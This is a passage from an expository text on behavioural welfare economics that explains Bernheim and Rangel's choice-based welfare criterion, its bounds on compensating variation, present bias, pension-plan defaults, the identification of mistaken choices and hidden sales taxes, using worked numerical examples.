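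The second is hard to dispute for anyone who judges welfare by choices at all, but the third is more open to challenge. Bernheim defends it by dividing welfare analysis into two steps. The analyst first uses all the available evidence to remove mistaken choices from the domain, then ranks the options using the choices that remain. If there were good grounds for calling a remaining choice a mistake, the analyst should have removed it in the first step. It would be inconsistent to keep it as evidence and then say the person should have chosen something else.

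This is a good argument, but it shows only that the analyst has no grounds for calling the remaining choices mistakes, not that they aren't mistakes. If a person misunderstood her options and nobody detected it, what she chose still counts as unimprovable under P* within the set she chose from. Bernheim accepts that P* may leave a lot undecided, and he thinks the gaps accurately reflect what the analyst doesn't know. In his view, analysts who want sharper conclusions should go back to the first step and look for better evidence about which choices to exclude.

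The theorem also limits the role of other evidence, such as happiness surveys, because once the analyst has settled the domain and knows the choices in it, those choices fully determine the ranking.

### Unanimity without several selves

P* has a simpler form when a person behaves consistently under each ancillary condition and is inconsistent only between conditions. Bernheim and Rangel cover this case in their Theorem 3, which requires two things. Every constraint set must occur under every ancillary condition, and her choices under each condition d must maximize some utility function u_d. Then

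x P* y exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every d.

In other words, P* ranks x above y when all the utility functions agree that x is better.

To see why, suppose that x has the higher utility under every condition. Someone who maximizes u_d under each condition d never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. Conversely, suppose that x P* y. Since every set occurs under every condition, she faces {x, y} under each d, and each time she is willing to take only x. So u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every d.

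In this illustration with invented numbers, a student's choices among a keyboard, a trackball and $20 in cash depend on which number she considered beforehand.

| Option | Utility after a low number | Utility after a high number |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | 6 | 9 |
| Cash | 8 | 5 |
| Trackball | 3 | 4 |

P* ranks the keyboard and the cash above the trackball, because both are above it in each column. It does not rank the keyboard against the cash, because their order differs between columns.

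Bernheim and Rangel apply the theorem to a model of the anchoring experiments. A person has an amount y of one good and z of another, and she chooses as if maximizing

u(y) + d × v(z)

where the anchor d can lie anywhere between a lowest value and a highest value. The difference between two bundles changes at a constant rate as d rises. So if one bundle is better at both the lowest and the highest anchor, it is better at every anchor in between, and the analyst needs to check only the two extremes.

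Suppose, again with invented numbers, that y is money with u(y) = y, z is bottles of wine, v is 10 for one bottle and 16 for two, and d runs from 0.5 to 2. Compare one bottle and $20 with two bottles and $15. The second bundle is worth 6d − 5 more than the first, which is −2 at the lowest anchor and 7 at the highest, so P* does not rank them. If the two bottles come with only $5, the difference is 6d − 15, which ranges from −12 to −3, so P* ranks one bottle and $20 above two bottles and $5. As the anchors move closer together, P* leaves fewer pairs unranked and approaches the standard criterion.

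Economists already had a criterion of this kind, called multi-self Pareto dominance. It treats a person as a group of selves, for example one for each date on which she makes decisions, and counts a change as an improvement if it is better for every self. The name comes from the term "Pareto improvement", which means a change that benefits everyone in a group. The obvious objection is that people don't contain several selves. Bernheim himself compares the idea to attributing a mild multiple personality disorder to everybody.

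Theorem 3 gives the same rankings without assuming several selves, because each u_d only summarizes a person's choices under one condition. The theorem requires that the student's choices be orderly after she considers a low number and orderly, in a different way, after she considers a high one. It doesn't require her to have a low-number self and a high-number self with separate interests. An analyst who thinks the student constructs her preferences on the spot can use the result just as well as one who believes in several selves.

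Both conditions of the theorem matter. The diner's circular choices do not maximize any utility function, even though no ancillary condition changes, so P* cannot be unanimity among utilities for her. The requirement that every set occurs under every ancillary condition fails for many choices over time. Someone deciding on Wednesday can no longer choose what to eat on Tuesday, so the sets she can face depend on the date. Bernheim and Rangel therefore do not use Theorem 3 to justify the multi-self criterion for people with present bias. P* still applies to such people, but it gives a different criterion from unanimity among their dated selves.

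## How large the gains and losses are, and how much stays undecided

P* can show that one option is better for someone than another, but an analyst weighing a tax against the services it pays for also needs to know how much better. Economists usually measure this in money. Conflicting choices can support more than one amount, so Bernheim and Rangel give two figures where the standard method gives one. The gap between them shows how much the person's choices leave undecided.

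### Two levels of compensation

The standard measure of a gain or loss is the compensating variation, the smallest payment that would make a person willing to accept a change. If the price of wine rises and a woman would need at least $20 to choher new situation over her old one, the rise costs her $20.

If she is prone to choice reversals, she might accept $20 under one ancillary condition and hold out for $25 under another. An analyst could call her adequately compensated only when she chooses the new situation under every condition, or as soon as she no longer chooses the old one under every condition. Bernheim and Rangel define a measure for each standard. Let x be anything she would choose before the change, and y anything she would choose after it with a payment of m. Then

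CV-A = the smallest m for which y P* x at that payment and at every larger one

CV-B = the largest m for which x P* y at that payment and at every smaller one

CV-A and CV-B are limits. Any payment above CV-A makes her better off than before the change, and any payment below CV-B leaves her worse off. A payment of exactly CV-A or CV-B may not be enough to show whether she is better or worse off.

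The definitions refer to "every larger" and "every smaller" payment because the framework's two basic assumptions allow very erratic choices, such as accepting $20 but refusing $25. If a person would be willing to choose any of several options before or after the change, the ranking has to hold for every pairing of an old option with a new one.

### A price rise under coherent arbitrariness

Ariely and colleagues called the pattern in their anchoring experiments, orderly choices around an arbitrary starting number, coherent arbitrariness. Bernheim and Rangel calculate CV-A and CV-B for a simpler version of their model of it, in which a person chooses as if maximizing

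y + d × v(z)

where y is the money she has left for other things, z is the number of bottles of wine she buys, and d is the anchor.

The following numbers are invented. Let v(z) be 10z − z²/2. When she has z bottles, a little more wine is worth d × (10 − z) dollars per bottle to her, and she buys wine until this value falls to the price. She makes her actual choices at d = 1, but other anchors could push d as low as 0.8 or as high as 1.4. When the price rises from $2 to $5, her purchases fall from 8 bottles to 5.

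Her loss has two parts. She used to spend $16 on wine and now spends $25, which is $9 more. She also goes without three bottles, which are worth d × [v(8) − v(5)], or 10.5d, to her. The payment that makes up for both is therefore

m(d) = 9 + 10.5d

| Anchor | Payment needed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $17.40 | CV-B |
| 1.0 | $19.50 | Standard compensating variation |
| 1.4 | $23.70 | CV-A |

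Bernheim and Rangel prove in Theorem 5 that in this model, when purchases fall after a price rise, the highest anchor gives CV-A and the lowest gives CV-B. The anchor affects only the value of the three bottles she gives up, not the extra $9, which depends only on what she buys.

Here the analyst can be sure that the price rise hurts her by at least $17.40. If the rise is a tax, it collects $15 from her, $3 on each of five bottles. She is better off overall if the government spends the money on something worth $25 to her, and worse off if it is worth only $16. If it is worth $20, her choices don't show whether she is better or worse off. The range matters more for what economists call the excess burden, which is her loss minus the revenue. The standard figure is $4.50, but her choices are consistent with anything from $2.40 to $8.70.

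Her choices also leave open how much wine she should buy. At a price of $5 she would buy 3.75 bottles at the lowest anchor and about 6.4 at the highest. Every quantity in between is a weak welfare optimum, so the analyst has no basis for saying that five bottles is too many or too few.

The two measures don't always add up consistently across successive changes. Suppose the price rises from $2 to $5 and then falls back to $2. By CV-A, she needs $23.70 to make up for the rise, while the fall, taken separately, is worth at least $17.40 to her. Together, the two steps give a net payment of $6.30, although the price is back where it started. With the standard measure, they would cancel out.

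Bernheim and Rangel do not see this as a problem. They say an analyst should find the right payment for a series of changes by comparing the beginning with the end directly. They also prove that if a person receives more than CV-A at every step, P* cannot rank her original situation above her final one, because P* has no cycles. But P* is not always transitive, so it may not rank the final situation above the original either.

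### When only the setting changes

If the options stay the same and only the ancillary condition changes, as when a shop reorders its shelves, CV-A is never below zero and CV-B is never above zero. The analyst therefore cannot say whether the person has gained or lost.

P* never ranks an option above one the person chose when both were available. The person chose from the same options both times, so P* cannot rank either choice above the other, and the comparison is undecided when there is no payment.

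In the wine example, suppose the price stays at $2 and the anchor falls from 1 to 0.8. She buys 7.5 bottles instead of 8, which saves her $1. The half bottle she gives up is worth 1.125d to her, or between $0.90 and about $1.58. She may therefore have gained up to 10 cents (CV-B is −$0.10) or lost up to about 58 cents (CV-A is about $0.58).

P* alone can therefore never show that a new label or a new order of options helped or harmed someone, however much it changed her behaviour. The same holds when an AI system decides how to present the options. To determine whether she gained or lost, an analyst has to exclude some of the conflicting choices. But the bounds still limit how large the gain or loss could be, so this shopper's choices are enough to refute a claim that the new anchor cost her $5.

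### Present bias and long horizons

The bounds in the wine example are fairly narrow because the anchor has a limited effect. With present bias they can be extremely wide. In the standard model, a person deciding at time t judges a plan for the present and future by

Uₜ = u(cₜ) + β × [δ u(cₜ₊₁) + δ² u(cₜ₊₂) + …]

Here cₜ is what she consumes at time t, and u(cₜ) is its value to her at that time. The number δ represents ordinary patience and reduces the value of each later period a little more. The number β, which is below 1, reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion.

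β causes choice reversals. Suppose β is 0.7, δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and u(c) = c. Well in advance, a person prefers $120 on the eleventh of the month to $100 on the tenth, because β reduces the value of both by the same proportion. When the tenth arrives, β no longer reduces the value of the $100 but still reduces that of the $120 to $84, so she takes the $100.

For Bernheim and Rangel, the options in this model are whole plans of consumption over time. The ancillary condition is the decision tree, which sets out what she can decide at each date and whether she can commit herself in advance. They assume that she correctly foresees her own later choices, and they let every choice count. Their Theorem 4 then uses a second, harsher way of valuing a plan:

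W₁ = u(c₁) + βδ u(c₂) + (βδ)² u(c₃) + …

In W₁, β applies again for each further period of delay, whereas in U₁ it applies only once. With u(0) set to zero, the theorem states that

plan A P* plan B exactly when W₁(A) > U₁(B).

Plan A has to win even when the analyst values it harshly and values plan B generously.

A small example shows where the repeated β comes from. Let β be 0.95 and δ again close to 1, and suppose a person can have $92 now or $100 in period 3. If she can commit to the $100 today, she does, because it is worth $95 to her now. But suppose she can't commit, and in period 2 she will be able to take $96 instead. She knows she will take it, since in period 2 the $100 will be worth only $95. Waiting therefore means getting $96 in period 2, which is worth $91.20 now, so she takes the $92. Because she chooses the $100 under one decision tree and rejects it under another, P* does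 not rank it against the $92.

Each extra period of delay allows another temptation of this kind, which can reduce the value of the later payoff by another 5%. The table shows the ratio of later to immediate payoff needed for P* to rank the later one higher. The ratio is 1.05 at every delay if payoffs are ranked by first-period utility, U₁, instead.

| Periods of delay | Multiple required by P* |
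|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 4.66 |
| 100 | 169 |
| 365 | about 135 million |

If the later payoff is less than 1.05 times as large as the immediate payoff, P* ranks the immediate payoff higher. For a delay of 30 periods, every multiple between 1.05 and 4.66 is undecided. P* ranks waiting higher only if the payoff grows by more than about 5.3% per period. That might be a demanding but possible return if a period is a year, but hardly any investment will achieve it if a period is a day.

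The verdict therefore depends heavily on the length of a period, which the formula doesn't specify. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with short periods and a β of around 0.95, their criterion may be useful only for problems with short horizons. It can evaluate putting off a chore for a few days, but it can settle little about saving for retirement. This is a serious limitation, because retirement saving is one of the main subjects economists apply the model to. Excluding choices made in stages would make the criterion much more decisive, but an analyst would need a reason to exclude them.

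Theorem 4 also gives the first period a special status. U₁ is never lower than W₁ for the same plan, so if P* ranks plan A above plan B, the person must also prefer A from the standpoint of the first period. An analyst who thinks that people understand their needs best when those needs are pressing may find this odd, because no one decided in advance to favour the earliest point of view. The result arises because later choices can't alter the past.

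### When inconsistencies are small

Economists often assume that the usual methods give roughly the right answer when people's choices are only slightly inconsistent. Bernheim and Rangel point out that nobody can check this without knowing the right answer for inconsistent choosers. They can use P* as a benchmark for the standard criterion.

They imagine a series of people whose choices come closer and closer to those of someone who maximizes a single continuous utility function. "Closer" means that in every situation in the domain, whatever the person chooses lies within a small distance of what the maximizer would choose, and that this distance shrinks towards zero. Under mild technical conditions they prove two things:

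1. For any margin, however small, P* eventually ranks one option above another whenever the first has more utility by at least that margin.
2. CV-A and CV-B both approach the standard compensating variation.

In the wine example, if the anchor can move d only between 0.98 and 1.04, CV-B is $19.29 and CV-A is $19.92. An analyst who ignored the anchor and reported $19.50 would be wrong by at most 42 cents. Bernheim and Rangel infer that economists can adopt their framework before they agree on how serious choice anomalies are, because adopting it will change little if the anomalies turn out to be minor.

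Present bias fits the pattern too, because W₁ and U₁ coincide when β reaches 1. The older multi-self criterion, as economists usually apply it, lacks this property. It assumes that each dated self cares only about the present and the future, so saving all consumption for the last period is always optimal, even for a person with no present bias, because any other plan would be worse for the last self.

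But the theorems concern limits, so an analyst can't use them to tell how small an inconsistency has to be before it can be ignored. If β is 0.99, a payoff 30 periods away needs to be 1.35 times as large as an immediate one, compared with 4.66 times if β is 0.95. At 365 periods, it still needs to be 39 times as large with β at 0.99, so a bias that looks negligible from one day to the next can leave a great deal undecided over a year.

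"Small" here refers to how far a person's choices stray from the maximizer's, regardless of how often they stray. Someone who chooses slightly more or less wine than usual every day is close to consistent, but someone who accepts a ruinous loan over a good one once in a thousand times is not, if that choice is in the domain.

### More than one person

Most policies affect many people, and economists usually judge them by Pareto efficiency. An outcome is efficient if no available change would benefit everyone. Bernheim and Rangel keep this idea and use each person's P* to decide what benefits her. An outcome x is a weak generalized Pareto optimum if there is no feasible outcome y such that y P* x for every person.

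At least one such optimum always exists. Whatever any one person would choose from the full set of feasible outcomes is an optimum, because her P* ranks nothing above it. That alone could justify giving everything to one person. However, Bernheim and Rangel's Theorem 6 shows that an analyst can start from any feasible outcome and find an optimum that no one's P* ranks below the starting point.

Inconsistent choices enlarge the set of optima. Suppose two people have ten bottles of wine to divide and plenty of money to trade with. One is the woman from the earlier example, whose anchor varies between 0.8 and 1.4. The other is unaffected by anchors and always values wine as she does when her anchor is 1. If her anchor were fixed at 1, efficiency would require five bottles each. Because her anchor varies, every division that gives her between about 4.4 and 5.8 bottles is a generalized Pareto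 optimum.

The economist Michael Mandler has worried that a large set of optima could paralyse policy, since almost nothing would count as an improvement. Bernheim and Rangel reply with another convergence theorem, which shows that the generalized optima approach ordinary Pareto optima as people's choices approach consistency. The set is therefore nearly as small as usual when the anomalies are modest. The result is reassuring for choices about wine, but less so for long-term saving under present bias.

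Bernheim and Rangel extend the first welfare theorem, the standard result that competitive markets are efficient, to consumers who may choose in almost any way, however inconsistent. If firms maximize profits, everyone takes prices as given, and all choices count as welfare-relevant, the market outcome is a weak generalized Pareto optimum.

1. Suppose some feasible alternative gave each consumer a bundle of goods that P* ranks above the one she chose.
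2. At market prices, each of those bundles must cost more than the one she chose. Otherwise she could have afforded it and chose something else, so P* would not rank it higher.
3. Together, then, the alternative bundles are worth more at market prices than everything people now consume.
4. If firms could produce them, at least one firm could make more profit than it does now, which contradicts the assumption that firms already maximize profits.

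Because the theorem assumes so little about consumers, Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the efficiency of markets depends on how firms behave and not on how consumers do. That seems too strong. The theorem can assume so little partly because the welfare criterion, P*, never overrules a choice. Whatever a consumer buys therefore counts as unimprovable within her budget, which is why the second step works.

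The conclusion can also be nearly uninformative, because an outcome is ruled out only if P* ranks some feasible change from it higher for every person. If one person's choices are so erratic that P* ranks nothing for her, every feasible outcome is a weak generalized Pareto optimum, including outcomes that waste most of what the economy could produce. Bernheim and Rangel define a stricter version that avoids much of this problem by also counting changes that benefit some people and are no worse for the rest. They show that the market outcome meets the stricter standard too if nobody ever chooses a bundle when one with more of every good is available.

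Even then, the theorem does not cover pollution or other ordinary market failures, or whether the outcome is fair. It can also fail once an analyst excludes some choices as mistaken. The theorem takes the ancillary conditions as given, but Bernheim and Rangel note that a more elaborate model could explain where those conditions come from and the theorem would still hold. So if sellers chose the frames that sold the most, the resulting purchases would still count as efficient, provided the analyst excluded none of them.

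### Default contributions to pension plans

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account that employees pay part of their salary into. Employers often match contributions up to some percentage of pay. An employee who makes no choice contributes at a default rate set by the plan, and many employees stay at that rate. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, asked which default rate is best for employees and how much their inconsistent choices leave undecided.

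Their study considers four possible reasons why employees stay with the default: the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring. The same behaviour can lead to different welfare judgments depending on the reason. If opting out takes real effort, a new default changes the options themselves, because it changes which contribution rate an employee can have without that effort. Some employees may then gain or lose unambiguously. But if opting out is effortless and the default works purely as an anchor, every rate is equally available before and after the change. Only the ancillary condition differs, so whether each employee gains or loses is undecided.

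Procrastination is a mixture of the two. Opting out takes some effort, but how burdensome it seems depends on when the employee thinks about it. In an invented example, filling in the form feels like a $600 burden to both Anna and Ben on the day, but only a $50 burden a month ahead. Anna would be $500 better off contributing 6% of her pay than nothing, while Ben would be $700 better off contributing nothing than 6%. The plan's default is zero, and their employer is considering raising it to 6%.

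With a default of zero, Anna never gets round to filling in the form, and Ben already has the rate he wants. With a default of 6%, Anna gains $500 without doing anything, while Ben fills in the form to opt out. Judging by his choices, that effort is a loss to him of between $50 and $600. If the employer adds up the dollars, the result could be anything from a net gain of $450 to a net loss of $100. An analyst who counts only decisions made in advance would recommend the new default, one who counts only decisions made on the day would reject it, and one who counts both would not reach a conclusion.

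Bernheim and colleagues ran this kind of comparison using models with realistic numbers. They found that the best default, the size of the welfare effects and the amount of ambiguity all depended on the explanation of behaviour and on which choices the analyst counted. Features of the plan also mattered, including whether it penalized employees who made no active choice. Even so, they found reasonably robust grounds for setting the default at either the highest rate that the employer matches or, contrary to common wisdom, zero.

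This result is useful because it rules out treating every default as equally defensible. But the two recommended defaults are far apart, and an employer choosing between them still needs a view about why its employees stay with the default. Testing several complete models one after another also makes it hard to see which feature of a model leads to its recommendation.

Field experiments can narrow down the explanations for default effects. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Enrolling employees by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. After further experiments, they attributed the effect largely to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different ways of saving.

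If the same causes are at work in 401(k) plans, the pure anchoring model matters less, and so does the case in which the sign is always undecided. But the mental effort is a real burden, and present bias means that an employee's choices imply different values for it at different times. Even an analyst who knows why Ben dislikes the form therefore can't tell whether to value the burden of filling it in at $50 or $600.

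## Deciding which choices are too suspect to count

The pension form costs Ben either $50 or $600, depending on whether the analyst trusts the decisions he makes a month ahead or those he makes on the day. She therefore has to decide which choice situations belong in the welfare-relevant domain. The choices she leaves out are suspect, which means she can use them to predict what Ben will do but not to judge what is good for him.

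Leaving situations out can add rankings to P* but never remove them, because fewer choices remain that could contradict a ranking. The range of the money measures narrows for the same reason. In the wine example, the cost of the price rise is between $17.40 and $23.70 when anchors range from 0.8 to 1.4. If the analyst had grounds to disregard choices made under anchors above 1.2, the upper figure would fall to $21.60.

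Excluding choices can make a ranking sharper without making it more accurate. An analyst who disliked Ben's decisions on the day could drop them and get a firm recommendation to raise the default. Bernheim and Rangel complain that behavioural economists often do something like this without admitting it, by calling one choice more indicative of "true preferences" than another. They want analysts to state every exclusion openly and, where possible, justify it by objective criteria.

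### Misunderstood options

Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice mainly when the person was wrong about what she was choosing from. If her actual options are the set X but she believes they are the set Y, her choice is poor evidence about the options in X. She may have noticed only a few of the options, forgotten a fact about their consequences, forecast those consequences wrongly, or learned too little from past experience. An analyst who knew exactly what she believed could keep the choice and treat it as a choice from Y. Bernheim and Rangel suspect that economists and psychologists usually can't determine this, so they would drop the choice.

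Bernheim and Rangel give the example of a man who picks x when someone describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. His choices alone give no reason to favor either one. But if the analyst learns that the room was dark, or that the man is blind, she should rely on his choice of x, because he probably missed the written part. A brain scan showing damage to his visual system would be equally good evidence. This evidence comes from outside his choices, but it bears only on whether he took in the information, not on whether x suits him.

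In another example, American visitors to London often look only to the left before stepping into the street, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Some are injured or killed. Bernheim says he would pull such a visitor out of the path of a bus, and he expects the visitor would thank him. It is harder to justify this without assuming that he knows what the visitor wants. Calling the step stupid is not an objective reason. Pointing to the visitor's later regret doesn't work either, because it favours the visitor's later view over the visitor's earlier one.

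Bernheim looks instead for signs that the visitor misunderstood his situation. These include that he looked the wrong way, that people often act on semi-automatic habits, and that he may say afterwards that he thought it was safe to cross. The analyst then checks what he does when he notices the traffic. If he waits, that choice conflicts with his choice to step into the road.

Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made in a suspect situation and conflicts with choices made in non-suspect situations. The definition requires both a misunderstanding and a conflict, because a person who misunderstands her options sometimes makes the right choice anyway, and a person who makes conflicting choices may have understood her options both times and weighed them differently.

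This definition avoids the circularity of the usual one, which treats a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Under the usual definition, an analyst must know those preferences to find the mistakes, and must remove the mistakes to find the preferences. In the street-crossing example, the analyst needs to know only what the pedestrian thought was coming down the road and what he does when he gets that right.

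Bernheim and Rangel apply the same reasoning to drug addiction, drawing on a paper they published in 2004. The brain's mesolimbic dopamine system learns how closely cues in a person's surroundings are associated with later rewards. Addictive drugs make this system malfunction and exaggerate the association. Someone who passes the place where she used to take a drug therefore chooses based on an inflated forecast of the reward. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude the choices she makes in the presence of such cues and rely on those she makes without them, such as a commitment made in advance.

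Bernheim does not extend this to every case of present bias by always trusting the earlier choice, because the evidence concerns what drugs do to one part of the brain. He adds that people on their deathbeds are said to regret working long hours, not working too little. He suspects that economists who side with the earlier choice on principle may be successful workaholics who think everyone should be like them.

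### Direct and indirect judgments

In his 2016 paper, Bernheim explains why a misunderstanding should disqualify a choice but an odd taste should not. He separates direct judgments, which concern things people care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern the means of getting them. Suppose Norma can have a red box, which contains apples, or a yellow box, which contains pears. She looked inside earlier but misremembers the pears as bananas. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears, so she takes the yellow box. Her direct judgment about fruit is sound, but her indirect judgment about the boxes is wrong, so a planner choosing for her should pick the red one.

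Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to a person's direct judgments: her life is her own, and only she has access to how her experiences feel. Neither reason requires her to have a true preference, or even to reach the same judgment every time. Both reasons also apply to her indirect judgments when she correctly understands how her options lead to outcomes. Bernheim calls misunderstanding this link "characterization failure."

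Bernheim and Taubinsky put the point in a formula. Suppose a person tries to solve

maximize u(g(x)) over the actions x in X

where g gives the outcome of each action and u is how she judges outcomes. Someone who objects to her choice must think that she is wrong about which actions are available (X), wrong about where they lead (g), unable to find the maximum, or using the wrong u. They count errors about X and g as characterization failure and rule out objections to u altogether.

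A failure to find the maximum is harder to deal with, because an analyst who doesn't know u usually can't tell whether a person failed to maximize it or was maximizing something else. Someone might order fruit in advance and then take cake at lunchtime. A critic who puts this down to weakness of will is assuming that the order for fruit expressed what she really wanted. If she wanted cake when she took it, the critic is objecting to u itself.

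The standard of proof for excluding a choice became stricter. Bernheim and Rangel originally allowed analysts without hard evidence to call a situation "provisionally suspect" if reasonable people would tend to agree that it made the options hard to understand. Others could then test how much the conclusions depended on that judgment. According to Bernheim and Taubinsky, Bernheim's later position is that a choice should count unless there is clear evidence that the person misunderstood the choice or did not choose what she judged best. They acknowledge that some writers would also exclude sadistic or immoral choices, which this standard does not allow.

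Much of the evidence can come from simple questions, such as asking Norma what is in the boxes before she chooses. What she says afterwards can also help, if the analyst interprets it carefully. "I wish I had picked the red box, I would have been happier with apples" may mean only that she has changed her mind, whereas "I forgot there were pears in this box" identifies an error. The analyst doesn't need to know that she was expecting bananas, only that she was wrong and would have picked the red box if she had remembered the pears.

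The method also works when nobody knows the correct answer. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. Her real chance of passing is unknown, so the analyst can't show directly that $60 is too low. But when asked what share of her recent science tests she passed, Norma says 70%, while her records show 90%. Reminded of this, she offers $80. If further questions reveal no other errors, the analyst counts the $80 offer and discards the $60 one. At a price of $70, her faulty memory would lead her to turn down a security worth $80 to her.

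An analyst can sometimes identify a mistake without knowing what the person misunderstood. Bernheim and Taubinsky cite a study of a large American firm where most employees chose health plans that were worse than another available plan whatever happened to their health. The low-deductible plans often cost more in extra premiums than they could ever save in deductibles. An analyst who assumes only that employees prefer more money to less can infer that they would have switched if they had noticed this.

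Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes a related study that goes further. In it, the economist Benjamin Handel found employees staying in a plan after it had become worse than another in every circumstance. He estimated that employees behaved as if they would switch only to a plan worth about $2,000 more. He left most of this switching cost out of his measure of welfare, on the grounds that so high a cost is hard to explain rationally. By Bernheim's stricter standard, staying in the worse plan is good evidence of a mistake, but the size of the $2,000 is not, because an employee who dreads paperwork may still fully understand her options.

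### Other proposed rules

Some proposed rules are meant to sort choices without considering what anyone understood. One keeps the choices that form a coherent pattern and ignores isolated exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel show what this coherence rule could achieve for present bias. With β at 0.95, P* did not rank $100 in period 3 against $92 now, because the person took the $92 when she expected to give in to a later offer of $96. She made that decision in stages, and many economists think that only a decision made all at once reflects a single point of view. If the analyst therefore excludes staged decisions, the only choices left between the two payments are those where she can commit herself in period 1. She then takes the $100, so P* ranks it higher. For a payoff 365 periods away, the multiple of an immediate payoff needed for P* to rank the later one higher drops from about 135 million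 to 1.05.

Their Theorem 11 gives the general result for a person who divides her wealth between periods by saving or borrowing at a fixed interest rate. Once the analyst excludes staged decisions, a plan is a welfare optimum exactly when it maximizes U₁, her utility as she sees it in the first period. If a plan falls short of that maximum, some other plan has a higher U₁ and slightly different consumption in period 1. After period 1, at most one of the two plans is still possible, so she can choose between them only in the first period, when she picks the one with the higher U₁.

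U₁ weighs the periods after the first against one another using only the ordinary discount factor δ. If the first period is short, the result is close to the long-run criterion, which treats β as a bias and ignores it. Theorem 12 gives the same optima if the analyst treats the person as a series of dated selves and assumes nothing about how later selves value the past. The first period dominates because the self in that period has no past, so the analyst's ignorance about how selves value the past doesn't affect it.

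Excluding decisions made in stages makes the analysis much more precise, but the reason for excluding them is weak. In the model, the person correctly foresees her own later choices, so she doesn't misunderstand anything when she decides in stages. Those decisions should therefore count under Bernheim's later standard.

Coherence doesn't work as a general rule for deciding which choices to count, because any single choice is coherent by itself, and Bernheim and Rangel admit that they can't say in general when a set of choices is too narrow. If the analyst drops only the circular diner's choice between fish and soup, the rest fit the ranking fish, pasta, soup. If the analyst keeps only her choices between pasta and soup and between soup and fish, they fit the ranking pasta, soup, fish. Coherent choices can also be mistaken. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine a man who likes oranges best, then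 bananas, then apples, but always mistakes apples for oranges. He consistently chooses apples over bananas, and his choices satisfy the weak axiom.

Another rule is to trust simple choices, ideally one-off choices between two options, because people are more likely to understand them. For present bias, this rule gives the same rankings as excluding staged decisions. It would also settle the jam example in favour of strawberry. But pairwise choices can form a cycle, as the diner's do, and people can misunderstand even a simple choice, as the American in London did when deciding whether to cross or wait.

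A preponderance rule would follow what a person usually chooses and disregard rare exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel object that there are many ways to count. An analyst can multiply the situations on either side by describing them in finer detail. In the case of present bias, a person would choose patiently on nearly all the dates from which they could view a trade-off between two later days, but if the analyst counts only the situations people actually meet, immediate temptation may be more common. The rare choices may also be the best guide. For example, someone who understands a loan only when a clerk sets out the repayments in a certain way chooses well only on those rare occasions.

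Letting a person decide which of her choices to trust can leave the dispute unresolved, even though it may seem more respectful than deciding for her. Bernheim and Rangel call her decision a meta-choice. If she plans to eat fruit but takes cake when the time comes, she has to make the meta-choice in advance, at a distance from the cake, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made that way.

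Adding a meta-choice to the domain cannot sharpen P*, since it is just one more choice situation. To gain anything, the analyst has to exclude the choice the person rejected, and she needs a reason for giving the meta-choice more authority. She could ask the person to choose between the meta-choice and the original choice, but that answer would need a justification too, and so on with no natural stopping point. The answers may also form a cycle, or each level may contradict the one below it.

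Meta-choices can also introduce new errors. In an example from Bernheim and Taubinsky, Norma earns $1 for each correct answer on a test of 100 questions, and she can pay to take the test in biology instead of history. She would get about 80 right in history and 85 in biology, so switching is worth about $5. But she believes she would get 70 in history and 95 in biology, so she will pay up to $25. Her misjudgment of her own abilities affects her choice between the tests but not her answers to the questions.

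### Sales taxes on and off the price tag

American shops usually leave sales tax off the price tag and add it at the till. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft (2009) asked how this affects the welfare cost of the tax. According to Rees-Jones, their field experiment and observational study both show that shoppers react less to a tax added at the till than to an equal rise in the posted price. Including the tax on the tag doesn't change the options, so whether the tag includes it is an ancillary condition.

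Chetty and his co-authors treat responses to posted prices as authoritative. When a tax is left off the price tag, they use purchases to predict how much people will buy, but not to measure what the goods are worth to them. This choice affects the welfare estimate. Suppose a shop sells 100 jars of honey at $10 each, and the government imposes a tax of $1 a jar. Sales would fall to 80 if the tag showed $11, but they fall only to 95 when the tax is added at the till.

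If shoppers reacted fully to the tax, the excess burden would be half of 20 × $1, or $10. With the hidden tax, only five sales disappear. Responses to posted prices imply that these jars were worth at most 25 cents more than $10 to their buyers, so the loss is half of 5 × $0.25, or about 63 cents. If the analyst instead inferred value from responses to the hidden tax, she would conclude that the five jars were worth up to $1 more than $10 and estimate the loss at $2.50.

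So a hidden tax can do less damage than a visible one, because it prevents fewer worthwhile purchases. Some shoppers buy honey that is worth less to them than the full $11, but the extra dollar goes to the government. Rees-Jones notes that this conclusion may not hold in richer models. The calculation above, for instance, assumes that the five lost sales are the least valuable ones. If shoppers differ in how much they notice the tax, some of those lost sales may be more valuable.

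Bernheim accepts the general approach but thinks the study does not justify excluding the purchases made under the hidden tax. The study's survey of shoppers leaving the store indicated that they knew about the taxes. Without a tag showing the price with tax, they may still not have thought about the tax as they shopped, but that would need evidence. Alternatively, such a tag may make people weigh the purchase differently, perhaps by reminding them that some of their money goes to the government. In that case, both kinds of purchase would count.

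Rees-Jones lists many ways shoppers could go wrong, such as not knowing the tax rate, not knowing which groceries are taxable, forgetting the tax, or adding it up badly. His list also includes shoppers who could work out the tax but decide that it isn't worth their time. Their purchases look the same as those of people who forgot, but it is much less clear that they made a mistake.

### Valuing the same asset twice

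Sandro Ambuehl, Bernheim and Annamaria Lusardi (2015) tested directly for misunderstanding in a study of whether financial education improves people's decisions. Course providers usually measure success by test scores or by whether people save more. Neither measure shows that anyone is better off, since a course may just pressure people into saving.

Bernheim explains the design with two assets. One is a $10 investment that earns 6% a day, compounded daily for 15 days. The other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. Both pay the same amount apart from rounding, because $10 × 1.06¹⁵ is $23.97. Someone who forgets about compounding and adds 60 cents a day will expect only $19 from the first. Participants state the most they would pay for each asset. Let q be a participant's valuation of the simply described asset and p her valuation of the complex one.

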